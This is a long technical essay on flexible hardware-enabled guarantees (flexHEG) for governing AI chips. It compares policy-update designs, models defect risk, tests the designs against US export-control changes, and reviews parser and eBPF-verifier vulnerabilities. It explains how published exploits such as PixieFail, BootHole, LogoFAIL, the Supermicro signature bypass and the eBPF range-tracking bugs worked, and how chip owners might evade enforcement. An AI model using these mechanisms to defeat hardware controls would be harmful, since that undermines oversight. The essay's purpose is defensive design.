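The most ambitious specification comes from David Dalrymple, known as davidad, who developed the original flexHEG concept. In his talk *flexHEG*, he proposed that authorities should be able to update policies "like every 10 minutes maybe", so that they could respond to an AI emergency. With staggered 90-day licenses, by contrast, a chip would keep running for an average of 45 days after an authority stopped renewing them, and longer if the owner had stockpiled licenses.

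Ten-minute updates would allow 144 new rule sets a day. No group of signatories could audit that many firmware images, or even that many new programs, so most updates would have to repeat the previous rules or change only a few numbers. Authorities could broadcast the updates over a one-way link, so even a data center with no outgoing connection could receive them. But if chips stopped whenever an update failed to arrive, a broken receiver could halt a data center within minutes.

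Davidad also wants the process for changing the rules to be changeable. One country could start with sole control and later hand it to a group of countries without new hardware, and a group could vote to change the number of votes it needs. Some updates would permanently narrow what future policies can do, so that states could make binding promises to chip owners.

How hard these promises are to enforce depends on the design. With a parameter file, an authority could promise never to set the cluster limit below 1,024, and the chip could enforce this with one extra comparison. With a rule language, the chip could reject any rule that mentions location, because a rule has to name each measurement it uses. A bytecode program is harder to restrict. The checker can list the helper functions the program calls, but the program might estimate the chip's location from the timing of messages it reads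 for another purpose. If the whole firmware can be replaced, the next version could leave the promise out unless a permanent layer underneath inspects each new version.

Petrie, Dalrymple and colleagues conclude in their 2025 report that early versions of flexHEG probably cannot restrict future updates. To restrict them, someone would have to define "phoning home" or "backdoor" precisely in a formal rule language that is general enough to be useful but simple enough to reason about. The permanent firmware layer would also have to be correct from the start, since nobody could repair it later. A loop-free rule language seems the best candidate, although its rules can only be as trustworthy as the measurements they refer to.

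A short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), prioritizes flexibility. It calls for the processor to use general-purpose computation so that decision-makers can change their requirements "without retooling the hardware". General-purpose computation allows more rules, but it makes it harder to prove what a future rule cannot do.

### How risk grows with trusted code

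Suppose exploitable defects occur independently, with an average of d per thousand lines of code. An engine of S thousand lines then contains dS defects on average. The chance that it contains none is exp(−dS), so the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−dS).

| Trusted code | d = 0.01 | d = 0.05 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 lines | 1% | 5% | 39% |
| 5,000 lines | 5% | 22% | 92% |
| 20,000 lines | 18% | 63% | over 99.9% |

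As a rough guess, a license counter might need 1,000 lines of code, a rule language 5,000 and a bytecode engine 20,000. The middle column is based on an assumed rate of one exploitable defect per 20,000 lines. At that rate, moving from a license counter to a rule language raises the chance of at least one exploitable defect by 17 percentage points, and moving on to bytecode raises it by another 41.

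The true value of d could be far from 0.05. Published defect densities usually count bugs that users reported or warnings from code-scanning tools. Many of these don't affect security, and the counts miss undiscovered flaws. Whether a defect is exploitable also depends on the attacker. A bug that only crashes the engine might be useless to a thief but useful to an owner whose chip fails open.

The number of lines is also a poor measure of risk. A hundred lines that read unsigned files are more exposed than a thousand that run only after a signature check. Cryptographic code that experts have attacked for years is probably safer than new code of the same length. A formal proof can reduce the risk without removing a line, and the circuits in Petrie's security blocks contain no lines of code. Defects also aren't independent, since one misunderstanding of the specification can produce several.

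Requiring two independently written engines to agree before the chip runs makes a rule harder to evade but increases the risk of blocking honest work. If each engine has 5,000 lines and a 22% chance of an exploitable flaw, an owner who wants to evade the rule needs a flaw in both, which has about a 5% chance of existing. But if the same 22% applied to flaws that wrongly block honest work, the chance that at least one engine had such a flaw would be 39%. Running two copies of the same code would not help with either problem, unless the cause were a physical fault in one of them.

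Replacing firmware spreads the risk over time. An update of 1,000 new lines every three months would add 20,000 lines over five years. On the same assumptions, the chance that at least one update introduced an exploitable flaw is 63%, the same as for a 20,000-line bytecode engine written once. If the rules changed only twice in that time, the chance would be about 10%. Bytecode is therefore worth its extra code only if rules change often and in ways that a simpler format could not express.

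### Testing the designs against past rules

US export controls offer a small test. After the original rule of October 2022, this history includes four changes:

- In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the condition on link speed and added one on performance per square millimeter.
- In January 2025 it announced the AI Diffusion Framework, which extended the controls on chips and added controls on models. Petrie and colleagues describe a requirement for some foreign data centers to keep model weights behind a "narrow, well-defined API", an interface that would prevent even staff with physical access from copying them.
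- In May 2025 the department announced that it would withdraw the framework.
- In January 2026 it introduced case-by-case review for chips such as the H200.

The actual rules governed sales, but in this hypothetical test, chips sold since 2022 had to enforce each new version themselves. Every engine could identify the chip's model and approximate country, and the parameter file had fields matching the 2022 rule, including a list of countries. The table shows how many of the four changes each design could have followed in full without new firmware.

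| Design | Chip applies the new rule itself | Officials decide and issue licenses |
|---|---|---|
| License counter | 0 | 3 |
| Parameter file | 1 | 3 |
| Loop-free rules | 2 | 3 |
| Checked bytecode | 2 | 3 |
| Firmware replacement | 0 | 3 |

The parameter file could have handled the withdrawal of the 2025 framework, but it had no field for performance per square millimeter. A rule language could have listed the affected models by name, using figures that officials had looked up, and so could a parameter file with a field for model names. No policy language could apply case-by-case review, because the chip would have to make the official's decision. None of the five designs could enforce the controls on model weights, because none of the 2022 engines had a helper function that could control where the weights went.

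The second column assumes that every design also accepts ordinary licenses. In that case, the simple license counter does as well as bytecode, because officials can apply new criteria when they decide whether to renew. But this gives them a great deal of discretion. They could shut down an owner's chips by quietly declining to renew, which conflicts with Davidad's requirement that hardware restrict owners only through openly disclosed policies. Petrie and colleagues note that an owner can show a license that an authority has issued, but it is harder to prove that the authority has not issued one.

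Four changes by one government are a weak basis for predicting treaties. Regulators wrote rules about sales partly because chips could not enforce anything else, so the record probably understates the demand for rules about use. The cap of 1,024 chips is a rule about use, and a license counter could not enforce it.

If a design cannot express a new rule, enforcement is delayed when the firmware can still be changed, and impossible on existing chips when the design is made of fixed circuits. Petrie estimates that a simple but robust piece of firmware takes six months to develop. If owners then have up to 90 days to install it, a new rule might take nine months to reach every chip, which is longer than the four months that passed before the department withdrew the Diffusion Framework.

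## Reading the policy: parser bugs and simple formats

A parser on the chip has to read any file an authority sends, whether it is a license, a rule or a whole new firmware image. The parser may be only a few dozen lines long, but it can be the first trusted code to handle a file that the owner or an outsider has altered. Phones, PCs and servers also use signature checks to keep out unauthorized code, and researchers have repeatedly found parser bugs that defeat those checks.

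### How a parser fails

Many formats store an item's length just before the item itself. Suppose a policy file gives the length of its list of countries as 500 bytes, but only 40 bytes remain in the file. A parser that doesn't check the length against the size of the file will read 460 bytes of whatever comes next in memory and treat them as countries. The error is more dangerous if the parser copies the 500 bytes into a space that holds 100, because it then overwrites 400 bytes of other data, which may include the address of the code that the processor will run next. Whoever wrote the file can then sometimes make the chip run instructions of their choosing.

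A parser can also check a length and still go wrong because of its own arithmetic. One example is in PixieFail, a group of nine flaws that the French security company Quarkslab published in January 2024. The flaws are in the code that loads an operating system over a network in EDK II, an open-source version of the firmware that starts PCs and servers. One function subtracts 12 from a length stated in a network message without first checking that the length is at least 12. The result has only 16 bits, so a length of 11 gives 65,535 instead of -1, and the function searches for data far beyond the end of the message.

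The 12 bytes in that example are the fixed part of an item that can contain other items. Nesting requires more checks, because each inner item has to fit inside the outer one as well as inside the file. Many parsers also call themselves once for each level of nesting and use a little more memory each time, so a file with thousands of levels can exhaust the memory and crash the chip.

Two pieces of code may also read the same bytes differently. In another of the PixieFail flaws, one function checks that the items in a message are complete before a second function uses them. The first function needs at least two bytes to examine an item, so if there is only one, it examines nothing and reports success. The second function then reads the missing byte from outside the message. In 2010 Dan Kaminsky, Meredith Patterson and Len Sassaman showed that the companies that issue website certificates and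 the browsers that check them could also read the same name differently, so an attacker could get a valid certificate for someone else's site.

A policy engine would face this risk whenever signatories review a policy with their own software. If a file contained the cluster limit twice, first as 1,024 and then as 1,000,000, the signatories' program might show the first value while the chip enforced the second, even though every signature was genuine.

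PixieFail affected many companies because so many build on EDK II. HotHardware's *Devs Scramble To Fix Nine PixieFAIL Firmware Security Flaws* lists Arm, Intel, Microsoft and three firmware suppliers among those affected. Data centers often start their servers over a network, and an attacker on the same local network could exploit the flaws without a password. Secure boot offered no protection, because the firmware parses the messages that give the program's location before it downloads and verifies the program. Two of the flaws could put the firmware in an endless loop, so that the computer never finished starting.

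Quarkslab reported the flaws in August 2023, and by mid-November EDK II's developers had patches for seven of them, all parsing errors. Each firmware supplier and computer maker then had to test and distribute its own version, and Microsoft asked Quarkslab to wait until May 2024 before publishing. Google simply deleted the code, because its Chromebooks did not use the package.

### Files outside the signature

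On a PC, secure boot checks the signature of each program in the startup sequence, but those programs also read settings and images that may be unsigned. GRUB2, the program that loads most versions of Linux, takes its settings from a text file that is usually unsigned. *There's a Hole in the Boot* (2020), a report by the firmware security company Eclypsium, describes a flaw called BootHole in how GRUB2 read this file. When a word in the file was too long for the space reserved for it, GRUB2 printed an error message and then copied the word anyway. An attacker with administrator rights could use this to take control of the startup sequence while every signature check still passed. The owner of an AI chip would already have administrator rights on the host computer.

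BootHole also affected computers that had never run Linux. Most PCs accept any GRUB2 version signed under Microsoft's certificate for outside software, so an attacker could install an old, vulnerable copy on a Windows machine. *An inside look at CVE-2020-10713*, by GRUB2's maintainers in Linux Today, reports that the Linux kernel, the small program that starts GRUB2, and the whole signing process also needed repairs. Vendors then had to revoke the old versions, which was risky. A few months earlier, Microsoft had withdrawn an update that revoked a single vulnerable copy of GRUB2 after it left some computers unable to start.

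One maker of bootable tools was protected from BootHole because it had added a signature check for the settings file. Its software still contained the vulnerable parser, but an attacker could no longer make the parser read a file of their own.

LogoFAIL, which the firmware security company Binarly disclosed in December 2023, provides a larger comparison of the same kind. Many computers display the manufacturer's logo as they start, and some let users replace it. Binarly fuzzed 12 of the parsers that read these images, feeding them large numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Binarly's *Finding LogoFAIL* (2023) reports 29 distinct bugs, of which the company judged 15 exploitable. The first crashes appeared within seconds, and some parsers crashed on ordinary images from the internet. The only parser in which Binarly found no bugs was based on an open-source project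 that many people had probably tested already.

Binarly found vulnerable parsers in 9,040 of the 16,709 devices it examined from ten manufacturers, but judged only 431 devices exploitable. All 431 came from Acer, Intel and Lenovo, which let users change the logo. Binarly judged none of Dell's 526 devices with vulnerable parsers exploitable, because Dell offered no way to change the logo and its signature covered the image. An owner with physical access would have more targets than Binarly's count suggests, because on some other devices the signature doesn't cover the logo and the owner could replace it directly in the memory chip.

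The repair again passed through several companies. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates reports of security flaws, lists separate entries for the three firmware suppliers involved. Those suppliers' customers then had to distribute the fixes. Two researchers had already shown in 2009 that a bug in a boot-logo parser could let malicious software survive on a computer, according to The Hacker News' *LogoFAIL UEFI Vulnerabilities* (2023).

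### Boot code that nobody can change

Secure boot has to start from code that an attacker can't replace, so manufacturers store a chip's first instructions in read-only memory. This also means manufacturers can't fix mistakes in those instructions. Three well-known flaws in such code all involve a recovery mode in which the chip accepts data over USB.

In 2018 the researcher Kate Temkin published a flaw in Nvidia's Tegra processors, which power the Nintendo Switch game console. The processors' code copied as many bytes as the connected computer requested, which let an attacker overwrite working memory and run unsigned code, according to The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018). The flaw affects some Tegra chips released before 2016, according to *CVE-2018-6242* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. Nvidia could correct it only in new hardware.

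The other two flaws affect Apple devices. The 2019 exploit checkm8 takes advantage of boot code that keeps using memory after releasing it. It works on phones from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X, and Hatleback, Dormann and Manion of CERT/CC concluded that replacing the device was the only certain remedy. In June 2026 the security company Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, which affects the next two generations of iPhone chips. The Hacker News (2026) traces it to a circuit that miscounts when it stores short USB messages, combined with a memory-protection setting that fails to confine the circuit's writes. Apple's A14 and later chips appear to be safe from it.

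Each exploit requires physical access to the device, which an AI chip's owner has. A policy parser in read-only memory could not be patched either, so the policy engine should be in firmware that the manufacturer can update. The read-only code should do little more than check that firmware's signature.

### Checking the signature first

If a chip checks a policy's signatures before parsing it, only the signatories can reach bugs in the policy parser. The chip's owner can attack only the code that reads the signature envelope, the part of the file that holds the signatures and identifies the signers.

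Recent flaws in Supermicro servers show how a system can appear to check the signature first without doing so. The flaws were in the baseboard management controller, a small computer on the server's main board that lets administrators manage the machine remotely. It is meant to accept only firmware that Supermicro has signed. According to The Hacker News (2025), the controller read the public key from its own memory, processed a table in the uploaded file that listed the signed regions, and then computed a fingerprint of those regions and verified the signature. An attacker could therefore supply a table that directed the fingerprint calculation to genuine content, while the controller installed altered code from elsewhere in the file.

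In *Have you patched?*, Ivanov (2026) recounts that Supermicro needed three rounds of repair. After the company fixed the first flaw, disclosed in January 2025, his team at Binarly bypassed that fix and then the next one. The successful fix, released in January 2026, in effect replaces a flexible file layout with a rigid one by allowing the important regions only at fixed positions. It also ensures that the signature covers the table itself, and it blocks older signed versions, because they use positions that the controller now refuses. Ivanov still objected that the company had not changed its signing keys and that, on one product line, the new checks ran in a less protected part of the controller than the old ones had.

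The case is directly relevant to flexHEG because Petrie and Aarne suggest that the management controller on an accelerator board could be replaced with one that serves as the guarantee processor. The firmware of whichever component hosts the policy engine should decide which bytes the signature covers without using information from the file. It should also copy the file into protected memory before checking the signature, so that the owner's host can't change the bytes between the check and the parser reading them.

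### Inputs that no authority signs

On Nvidia's H100 generation, a security processor already checks firmware signatures before the GPU's management processor starts. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of Nvidia's confidential computing features, describes how the management firmware then keeps exchanging messages and blocks of memory with driver software on the owner's host. Correctly signed firmware therefore still has to parse input from a potential adversary.

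The owner's workload declarations and cluster maps, which no authority signs, would expose a policy engine in the same way. Some measurements come from circuits inside the chip and need little parsing, but others, including the operation logs with up to a million entries, come from other chips. A signature from the sending chip can show that a log came from an approved device, but an owner who has broken into one chip can use it to send malformed logs to all the others.

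Public notices about Nvidia's AI hardware don't show how often such code fails. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) reports that a privileged attacker could make the firmware of the DGX Spark, a desktop AI machine, write outside its intended memory, but gives no cause. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-33194* (2025) lists an earlier DGX Spark flaw under the category for software that checks input before, rather than after, converting it to a standard form.

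Two notices concern data-center products. Cybersecurity Help's *SB20260507109* (2026) attributes a low-severity flaw in a microcontroller on B300 boards to insufficient input checking. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-23301* describes a configuration error that could open unsafe debugging access on Hopper and Blackwell systems, so better parsing would not have helped. None of the four notices establishes a parser bug in the firmware most likely to host a policy engine, but they are too brief to rule one out.

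### Language-theoretic security

Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson, Sergey Bratus and Anna Shubina developed a general explanation for these failures in papers from 2011 onward. Their approach, language-theoretic security, treats the set of valid inputs to a program as a formal language with an exact grammar. The program should first run a recognizer, which decides whether the whole input belongs to the language, and act on the input only if it does. Many real programs instead check one field, act on it, and then check the next, so a bad input can change the program's state before the program rejects it.

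The grammar should also be as simple as the task allows. The linguist Noam Chomsky ranked grammars by the kind of machine needed to recognize them. The simplest are regular grammars, which a machine with a fixed amount of memory can handle. Context-free grammars allow nesting to any depth and need a stack, a memory that grows with each level. Languages at the top of the hierarchy need a general-purpose computer, and for some of them no program can correctly decide, for every input, whether it is valid.

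Simple formats also make it easier to rule out disagreements between parsers. An algorithm can determine whether two grammars accept exactly the same inputs if both are regular, or if both are deterministic context-free grammars, which a machine can parse without guessing. No algorithm can do this for all context-free grammars. If signatories and chips use different software to read a policy, only a fairly simple format makes it possible to prove that the two programs accept the same files.

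Even a rule that combines measurements can fit a regular grammar. An authority could write the earlier rule about license age, cluster size and registered runs as a table with two rows, and the chip would allow the workload if every condition in either row held:

```
row 1:  license.age_days <= 90    cluster.chips <= 1024
row 2:  license.age_days <= 90    run.registered = 1
```

With one byte for the measurement, one for the comparison and eight for the value, each condition takes 10 bytes and the whole rule takes 40. The parser needs no stack because nothing is nested. But some rules grow quickly. A rule with ten either-or conditions that must all hold would need 2^10 = 1,024 rows of ten conditions each, or about 100 kilobytes. Nesting up to a fixed depth would be more practical for such rules.

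Applied to the cases above, the theory has a mixed record:

| Case | Would strict recognition have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| BootHole | Only if failed recognition had also stopped the program |
| LogoFAIL | Partly; some parsers crashed on valid images |
| PixieFail | Yes for seven flaws; the other two involve predictable random numbers |
| Tegra | Yes, if the grammar had limited the requested length |
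| checkm8 | No; the code mismanaged its own memory |
| usbliter8 | No; the circuit writes to memory before software can check the message |
| Supermicro | Only with a grammar that fixed the position of every region |
| Nvidia debugging access | No; the fault was in a setting |

BootHole is the most awkward case for this advice, because GRUB2's developers had followed much of it. They wrote a grammar and generated the parser from it with the standard tools flex and bison. The generated code detected that the word was too long and called an error-handling routine, relying on that routine never returning. But the routine, which GRUB2's programmers had written themselves, did return, so parsing continued. A recognizer is useful only if the surrounding program rejects the input when the recognizer reports an error.

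Supermicro's forged tables were well formed, so a recognizer for the original format would have accepted them. Strict recognition could have stopped the attack only if someone had first decided that a valid image has a single layout. Under the theory, grammars should be simple, but its users still have to work out which inputs are safe.

### A 38-byte license

A license of the kind described earlier could use this fixed record, where the numbers on the left are byte positions:

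```
 0-1    record version
 2-17   device identity
18-25   expiry time
26-33   usage limit
34-37   minimum firmware version
```

The fields take 2, 16, 8, 8 and 4 bytes, or 38 in total. The parser checks that the record is exactly 38 bytes long and copies each field from its fixed position. It reads no lengths from the file, so the owner cannot falsify one. Every 38-byte string can be read in exactly one way. The remaining checks are comparisons to confirm that the chip supports the version, the identity is its own, the license has not expired, and the running firmware is new enough.

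The envelope can also have a fixed size. Suppose five of seven authorities must sign, each with a common type of 64-byte signature. One byte can mark which five signed, so the whole file is 38 + 1 + 5 × 64 = 359 bytes. The chip rejects a file of any other size and checks that exactly five of the seven marks are set. It then verifies the five signatures over the first 38 bytes and parses those same bytes.

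Even in this format, values can be misinterpreted. Processors differ in the order in which they store the bytes of a number, so a firmware version written as 7 on one system can be read as 117,440,512 on another unless the specification fixes the order. The specification must also state the units, because an eight-byte usage limit can hold 344 years of clock cycles at a typical speed but only a few hours of operations, as with the operation counter described earlier.

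CBOR, a compact format common in small devices, is self-describing, meaning that each item starts with a code that gives its type and its size or value. With a one-byte label for each field, the same license would take 39 bytes for typical values and at most 49, so the two formats hardly differ in size. But CBOR allows five encodings of the number 1 and 120 orderings of the five labeled fields. A parser has to loop over the fields, decode each type and length, and handle missing or repeated fields, unknown labels and nested items. CBOR's standard defines a stricter form with one permitted encoding for each value, but the parser then has to check that the file follows it.

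X.509, the format of website certificates, adds further complications by nesting items several levels deep, storing lengths in fields that vary in size, and allowing several types of text for names.

As a rough guess, the fixed parser might take 30 lines of code, a small CBOR parser 2,000 and an X.509 parser 5,000. At the rate assumed earlier, one exploitable defect per 20,000 lines, the chance of at least one defect would be about 0.15% for the fixed parser, 10% for CBOR and 22% for X.509. The true rate could be much higher for code that reads unsigned files, so the order of checking matters more for CBOR than for the fixed record.

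Self-describing formats are usually favored because authorities can add fields later and older parsers can skip those they don't recognize. This is more useful for optional information, such as a note for auditors, than for restrictions. If a new license includes a cluster limit and an older chip skips that field, the chip runs without the limit. X.509 deals with this by letting issuers mark a field as critical, which requires software that doesn't recognize the field to reject the certificate. Under the same rule, an older chip would stop until its owner updated the firmware, just as it would on receiving a fixed record with an unknown version number.

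### Parsers with proofs

Fixed records will not work for workload declarations, which vary in length and come from the owner. For these, developers could use a verified parser generator, which turns a description of a format into code and a mathematical proof that the code reads the format correctly. The best-known example is EverParse, from Microsoft Research and its collaborators. Its proofs show that the generated C code never reads outside the input, that its arithmetic never wraps around, and that it accepts exactly the inputs the description allows. They also show that the code never reads the same byte twice, which protects the engine if another program changes the input between reads.

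In a 2022 paper, Nikhil Swamy and colleagues reported that Microsoft had used the tool in the Windows kernel for a year, mainly in the networking part of Hyper-V, its system for running virtual computers. Generated parsers had replaced handwritten code for nearly 100 kinds of message. Hyper-V is closely comparable to a guarantee processor because it also has to parse messages from customers who may be hostile, at a speed that customers will accept.

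The tool's format language resembles ordinary C data definitions, and the proofs run automatically, so a developer doesn't need to write any. The developer still has to describe each format exactly, which can be slow if the existing documentation is incomplete, and fit the generated code into a program written for another parser. If the tool can't express a format, someone with expertise in formal proof has to extend it. The guarantee also depends on the correctness of the prover and of the compiler that turns the C code into machine code, although neither has to run on the chip.

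Tahina Ramananandro and colleagues extended this approach to CBOR in 2025. They proved that data in the strict form has only one valid encoding, and they produced parsers that handle nested data in constant stack memory, so very deep nesting can't overflow the stack. They also generated a verified implementation of a standard for signed CBOR files. A policy engine could therefore use CBOR without a handwritten parser, though its designers would still need to decide what the chip should do with fields it doesn't recognize.

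Verified parsers would have prevented most of the PixieFail flaws, but a proof about a format doesn't cover what the rest of the program does with the result. An error handler like GRUB2's could still ignore a correct rejection, and a format description that let the file choose its own signed regions would still have accepted the forged tables in the Supermicro case.

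## Checking policy programs before they run: the record of eBPF

A policy file that contains a program can parse correctly and still do harm, because the program's instructions might read the firmware's memory or overwrite the code that enforces the rule. The bytecode design described earlier therefore puts a program checker between the parser and the interpreter. Linux has run such a checker in public for more than a decade as part of eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter), which lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core part of the operating system that controls the whole machine. Cloud companies use eBPF to route network traffic, and administrators use it to find out why a server is slow.

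### How a program gets into the kernel

A developer usually writes an eBPF program in C and compiles it into bytecode for a virtual processor with eleven 64-bit registers. The program also gets a small block of scratch memory, the stack. When the developer's software hands the bytecode to the kernel, the checker, known in Linux as the verifier, examines it first. The checker follows each path the program could take, without running it, and records whether each register holds a number or a memory address and which values are possible. If any path contains an instruction that could break the rules, the kernel refuses the whole program.

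A compiler inside the kernel then translates the accepted bytecode into machine code, which runs whenever a chosen event occurs, such as the arrival of a network packet. The program calls helper functions to reach the rest of the kernel and keeps data between runs in tables called maps, which ordinary software can also read and change.

The safety of this arrangement depends heavily on the checker. *SoK*, a review of eBPF's memory safety by Huang, Sampson and colleagues, points out that helper functions generally rely on the checker to have tested their arguments and don't test them again when a program calls them, so they won't stop a bad program that the checker has let through.

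### Tracking the range of a number

Suppose a policy engine keeps eight measurements of 8 bytes each in a 64-byte buffer, and a policy program reads measurement number x, where x comes from the owner's host:

```
if x > 7: stop
offset = x * 8
value = read 8 bytes at (buffer + offset)
```

The checker starts by allowing x any value from 0 to 2^64 − 1. If the program gets past the first line, x must lie between 0 and 7, so the offset lies between 0 and 56. The read can then reach at most byte 63, the last byte of the buffer, and the checker accepts the program. Without the first line, the checker would have to reject it, even if no host ever sent a number above 7.

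Now suppose that the first line compares only the lower 32 bits of x with 7, as eBPF instructions can, and that a faulty checker concludes that all of x is at most 7. The owner's host sends 4,294,967,299 (2^32 + 3). The lower 32 bits equal 3, so the program continues. The checker calculated a maximum offset of 56, but the program reads memory about 34 billion bytes past the start of the buffer.

To avoid such mistakes, Linux's checker keeps five records for every register. Four are ranges of possible values, which treat the contents as a signed or unsigned number of 64 or 32 bits. The fifth is a pattern that marks each bit as 0, 1 or unknown. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) shows how the checker can use one record to make another more precise. If the pattern is 01x0, the register can hold only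 4 or 6, so the checker can narrow a range of 2 to 6 down to 4 to 6. To get this precision, the checker has to update all five records correctly for every arithmetic instruction and every comparison.

*Validating the eBPF Verifier via State Embedding* (Sun and Su, 2024) describes a real error of this kind, which was fixed by deleting one type conversion. The checker mishandled programs that stored a negative constant on the stack. A 64-bit −1 consists of 64 ones, but the checker first converted the constant to an unsigned 32-bit number, so it recorded 32 zeros followed by 32 ones. Everything it later calculated from that value was wrong. Sun and Su showed that a program could exploit the difference to write more bytes than the checker expected, and from there take full control of the machine.

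### Eleven times its first size

The checker first appeared in Linux 3.18, at the end of 2014. By version 6.11, ten years later, it had grown 11-fold to more than 22,000 lines, according to Huang and colleagues.

Developers kept letting programs do more, and each new capability needed its own checks. Support for one style of loop, in which a program steps through a list by calling special kernel functions, added 595 lines to the checker in 2023. The checker now distinguishes more than twenty kinds of memory that an address can point to, each with its own rules. Developers also added code to fix mistakes, including 93 lines in 2024 to prevent an integer overflow.

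Some of the code exists only to keep the checking fast. A program with 20 branches in a row can take about a million paths, so the checker skips a path when it has already approved another that reached the same point in an equivalent state. Because of a flaw disclosed in 2023, the checker failed to track that one register's value depended on another's, so it treated a dangerous path as equivalent to a safe one and skipped it.

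New features also left gaps in old checks. Linux 5.8 introduced a helper function that reserves space in a buffer and returns its address, or zero if the buffer is full. Programs must not do arithmetic on such a result before testing it for zero. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) traces one serious vulnerability to the checker's list of address types on which arithmetic was forbidden, because nobody had added the new type. The checker could then record a register's value as 0 when it was 1, and an attacker could use that error to access any kernel memory.

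A list of permitted types would have been safer, because the checker would have refused the new type until someone approved it. The designers of a policy checker could likewise list what is permitted without making its code larger. Their mistakes would then tend to block valid policies, which signatories can discover in testing, whereas a missing entry in a list of prohibitions goes unnoticed.

Huang and colleagues examined 85 automated crash reports and 17 catalogued vulnerabilities from 2024. They found faulty checks, missing checks, and faults in other parts of eBPF that the checker never examines because it looks only at bytecode. In one case from 2021, a missing check let programs pass arguments that made certain helpers access memory outside a buffer.

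### Counting the flaws

*Analysis of the eBPF Vulnerabilities in the Linux Kernel* (Rizza, Sisto and Valenza, 2026), a study from the Politecnico di Torino, counts 249 eBPF entries published between 2014 and April 2025 in CVE, the public catalog of disclosed vulnerabilities. Recent years are hard to compare with earlier ones because the kernel's developers took over assigning Linux entries in February 2024 and began to catalog almost any fix that might affect security.

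Chen and colleagues searched more widely, collecting 11,388 records from 2016 to 2025 and reducing them to 2,766 instances. Of these, 2,439 (88%) came from the kernel's history of code changes. They counted a change if it touched eBPF code and the evidence, mainly its description and the files it altered, indicated that it fixed a defect. They did not test whether an attacker could have exploited each defect, so an unknown share of the 2,766 repairs fixed vulnerabilities. In spot checks, they judged 96.7% of 600 retained records correct and found 5% duplication among 200 code changes.

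The table leaves out 172 instances in tools that run outside the kernel. Its last two columns use Chen and colleagues' count of basic blocks (stretches of code without a branch) in the main eBPF files of Linux 5.10.

| Part of eBPF | Repaired defects | Share | Basic blocks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime (helpers, maps, attaching and running programs) | 1,851 | 71% | 12,503 | 64% |
| Checker | 520 | 20% | 5,273 | 27% |
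| Compiler | 222 | 9% | 1,792 | 9% |

The runtime has most of the defects, but it also has most of the code, so the comparison gives little reason to think that a line of runtime code is much more error-prone than a line of the checker. The comparison is rough, because the defects come from ten years of versions and many kinds of processor, while the blocks come from one version on one kind of processor. Chen and colleagues also print a second breakdown, with 1,577 defects in the runtime, 389 in the checker and 151 in the compiler. They do not explain why its total is smaller, but the proportions are similar.

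Huang and colleagues, by contrast, describe the checker as the part of eBPF with the most CVE entries. Both rankings can be right. A runtime defect may only crash the machine under rare timing, whereas a checker that accepts a bad program can give the program's author control of the whole kernel. Researchers and attackers therefore have good reason to look for checker bugs first, and maintainers have good reason to catalog them.

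### Testing and proving the checker

Fuzzing is the usual way to test kernel code. Chen and colleagues ran Syzkaller, the standard fuzzer for Linux, on version 5.10 for 72 hours. It executed about 140 million test inputs and produced three kinds of reproducible crash, all caused by the same mistake in one type of buffer. Their collection lists 514 defects for that version. The fuzzer reached 47% of the blocks in the checker's main file but found no defects in the checker.

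In Chen's experiment, Syzkaller kept 4,165 inputs because they reached new code. Only 642 of them tried to load a program, and the checker accepted 368 of those. Many of the inputs exercised maps and other runtime code with no program loaded. This also weakens an inference by Huang and colleagues, who cite 325 memory errors that an automated service based on Syzkaller had reported in eBPF since 2016 and conclude that the checker must have wrongly accepted a program in every case.

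A fuzzer that waits for crashes has a deeper problem with a checker. When the checker wrongly accepts a program, nothing crashes, and the program may behave perfectly well until someone writes a malicious version. Sun and Su found a way to make the checker expose its own errors:

1. They run a program that the checker has accepted and note the actual values in its registers, for example that a register holds −1 at a certain point.
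2. They insert a new test at that point. If the register equals −1, the program does something forbidden.
3. They submit the altered program to the checker, which ought to reject it, because the forbidden step really can happen.

If the checker accepts the altered program, its records must wrongly rule out −1 as a value of the register at that point. This method found 15 previously unknown errors in the checker's logic in one month, and developers had fixed 10 of them by the time of publication. Two of the 15 were exploitable, and one of those had been in Linux for four years. NCC Group, a security company that reviewed the checker's source code for the eBPF Foundation in 2024, also reported a flaw that could let a program read and write arbitrary kernel memory.

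Some of the errors Sun and Su found were in range tracking, which other researchers had already covered with mathematical proofs. The most extensive proofs come from Agni, an earlier tool from Vishwanathan's group. Agni converts the kernel's range-tracking code into logical formulas and has an automatic prover look for counterexamples. It proves soundness for each arithmetic instruction and comparison, meaning that if the real values lie within the recorded ranges before the instruction, the real results lie within the recorded ranges afterwards. Vishwanathan and colleagues report that this holds up to a pre-release of Linux 7.1. But the proofs do not cover how the checker tracks the stack or decides which paths to skip. Sun and Su also warn that a specification may be incomplete or may not match the code.

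Agni's property also covers only values that can occur, so it doesn't apply on branches that can never run, and this gap caused trouble for years. For example, the checker's bit pattern for a register may show that it holds exactly 15 while its range is still 0 to 15. If the program then tested whether the register was at most 10, an older version of the checker consulted only the range and began to explore the "yes" branch, which can never run. It cut the range to 0 to 10, combined this with the bit pattern, and got a range with a minimum of 15 and a maximum of 10.

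When the checker detected the impossible range, it reset the register to "any value" and continued. It might then reject a safe program because of an instruction that could never execute, or count dead code toward its limit on checked instructions. In one production failure, the checker rejected valid programs from Cilium, a widely used networking tool, after servers restarted, and an entire cluster lost its network connections. AI chips that fail closed could likewise stop if their checkers rejected a policy that every signatory had approved.

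Vishwanathan and colleagues' repair tests, before the checker explores a branch, whether any number satisfies all five records at once. This is harder than comparing ranges, because the numbers that fit a bit pattern can have gaps between them. The pattern x10x, for example, allows only 4, 5, 12 and 13, so the range 7 to 9 contains none of them even though it lies between 4 and 13. Their function goes directly from 7 to the next number that fits the pattern, which is 12. Since 12 is greater than 9, the program can never take the branch. They proved the function correct for all 64-bit inputs, and Linux has adopted it. The full check caught all five past errors on which they tried it, gave the same verdict as the old checker on 5,563 existing test cases, and added about 1.5% to checking time.

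### Who may load a program

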